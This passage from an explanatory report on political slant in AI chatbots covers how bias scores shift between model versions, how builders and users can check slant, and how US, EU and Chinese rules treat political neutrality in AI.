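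A product that passes a test for slant can fail it after the supplier updates the model. Phan and colleagues' two scores averaged 64.7 percent for GPT-5, 52.1 for GPT-5.1, 43.0 for GPT-5.2 and 57.2 for GPT-5.5. In July 2025, Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation changed within a day from misinformation to low birth rates, after Elon Musk called the first answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning.

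Builders can therefore keep a fixed set of prompts and run it on a schedule and before they switch versions. Running the same prompts on a second model whose version hasn't changed helps them interpret changes in the scores. If both models' scores drop together, the grader has probably changed. If only the supplier's model drops, builders need to look at the product.

### What users can change

Users can ask neutral questions, request the strongest case for each side and open the cited sources. They can also turn off memory, though the Algorithms+Elections Project found that memory shifted ChatGPT's election answers only slightly.

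Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* proposes that companies make the choice of viewpoint visible. Its author, who discloses consulting income from Meta, built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers versions from named political perspectives. Users could then see a slant that an assistant might otherwise infer from their history. But few users may open a second answer, and those who always pick their own side could develop a narrower view. The author's earlier research found that Democrats and Republicans each liked answers from their own side but liked neutral answers best, which supports making the neutral version the default.

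### Rules in the United States, the European Union and China

The US executive order of July 2025 covers only federal purchases. A vendor that breaks the neutrality terms in its contract may have to pay for removing the system. As of October 2025, it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). In December, the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies, but it did not set a passing score for a neutrality test.

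The rules bar developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model can therefore argue for one side on request. Free Systems warns that this exception could encourage companies to guess what users want to hear.

The EU AI Act imposes no general duty of political neutrality. It classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk and sets requirements for their data, documentation and human oversight, but a general chatbot usually has no such purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and give technical information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harm to democratic processes. A strong slant in a widely used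 model might count as a systemic risk, but the Act sets no threshold for slant.

China regulates the content itself. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A model that refused everything sensitive would therefore fail, which may help explain why DeepSeek's R1 usually gave stock statements favourable to China instead of refusing.

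### Whether such rules limit slant or impose it

The case for government rules is that companies otherwise set their own baseline, and few customers have the power to make them explain it. A government can demand test results and system prompts as a condition of a large contract. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed tests within four months of the US order, and Fortune (2025) links Anthropic's publication to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing is only weak evidence that the order led to these publications, because Anthropic had been reporting political bias assessments since February 2025.

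The argument against requiring neutrality is that whoever enforces it also defines it. Brookings notes that the US order lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as examples of ideological bias. Researchers study both, and a vendor might make its model vague about the evidence to protect its contract, even if no official complained. If the vendor sold the same model to the public, everyone would get the vaguer answers. A later administration could use similar wording against different ideas.

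So far, there is little sign that the US order has pushed models to the right or made them more neutral. Brookings tested mainstream chatbots in late 2025 and found no meaningful conservative shift except in Grok, whose owner had his own reasons to change it. In the *Washington Post* test in June 2026, most of the models still leaned left.

The danger depends largely on what a rule requires. A rule that makes companies publish prompts, tests and results lets people with different politics check a model themselves, whereas a list of suspect ideas or required values leaves the judgement to officials. Brookings recommends a shared industry standard that outsiders can test. For disputes about values, that standard could use approval ratings from both sides, as Stray and colleagues did. Neither the company nor the government alone would then decide what counts as balanced, although someone would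 still have to choose the issues and the raters.
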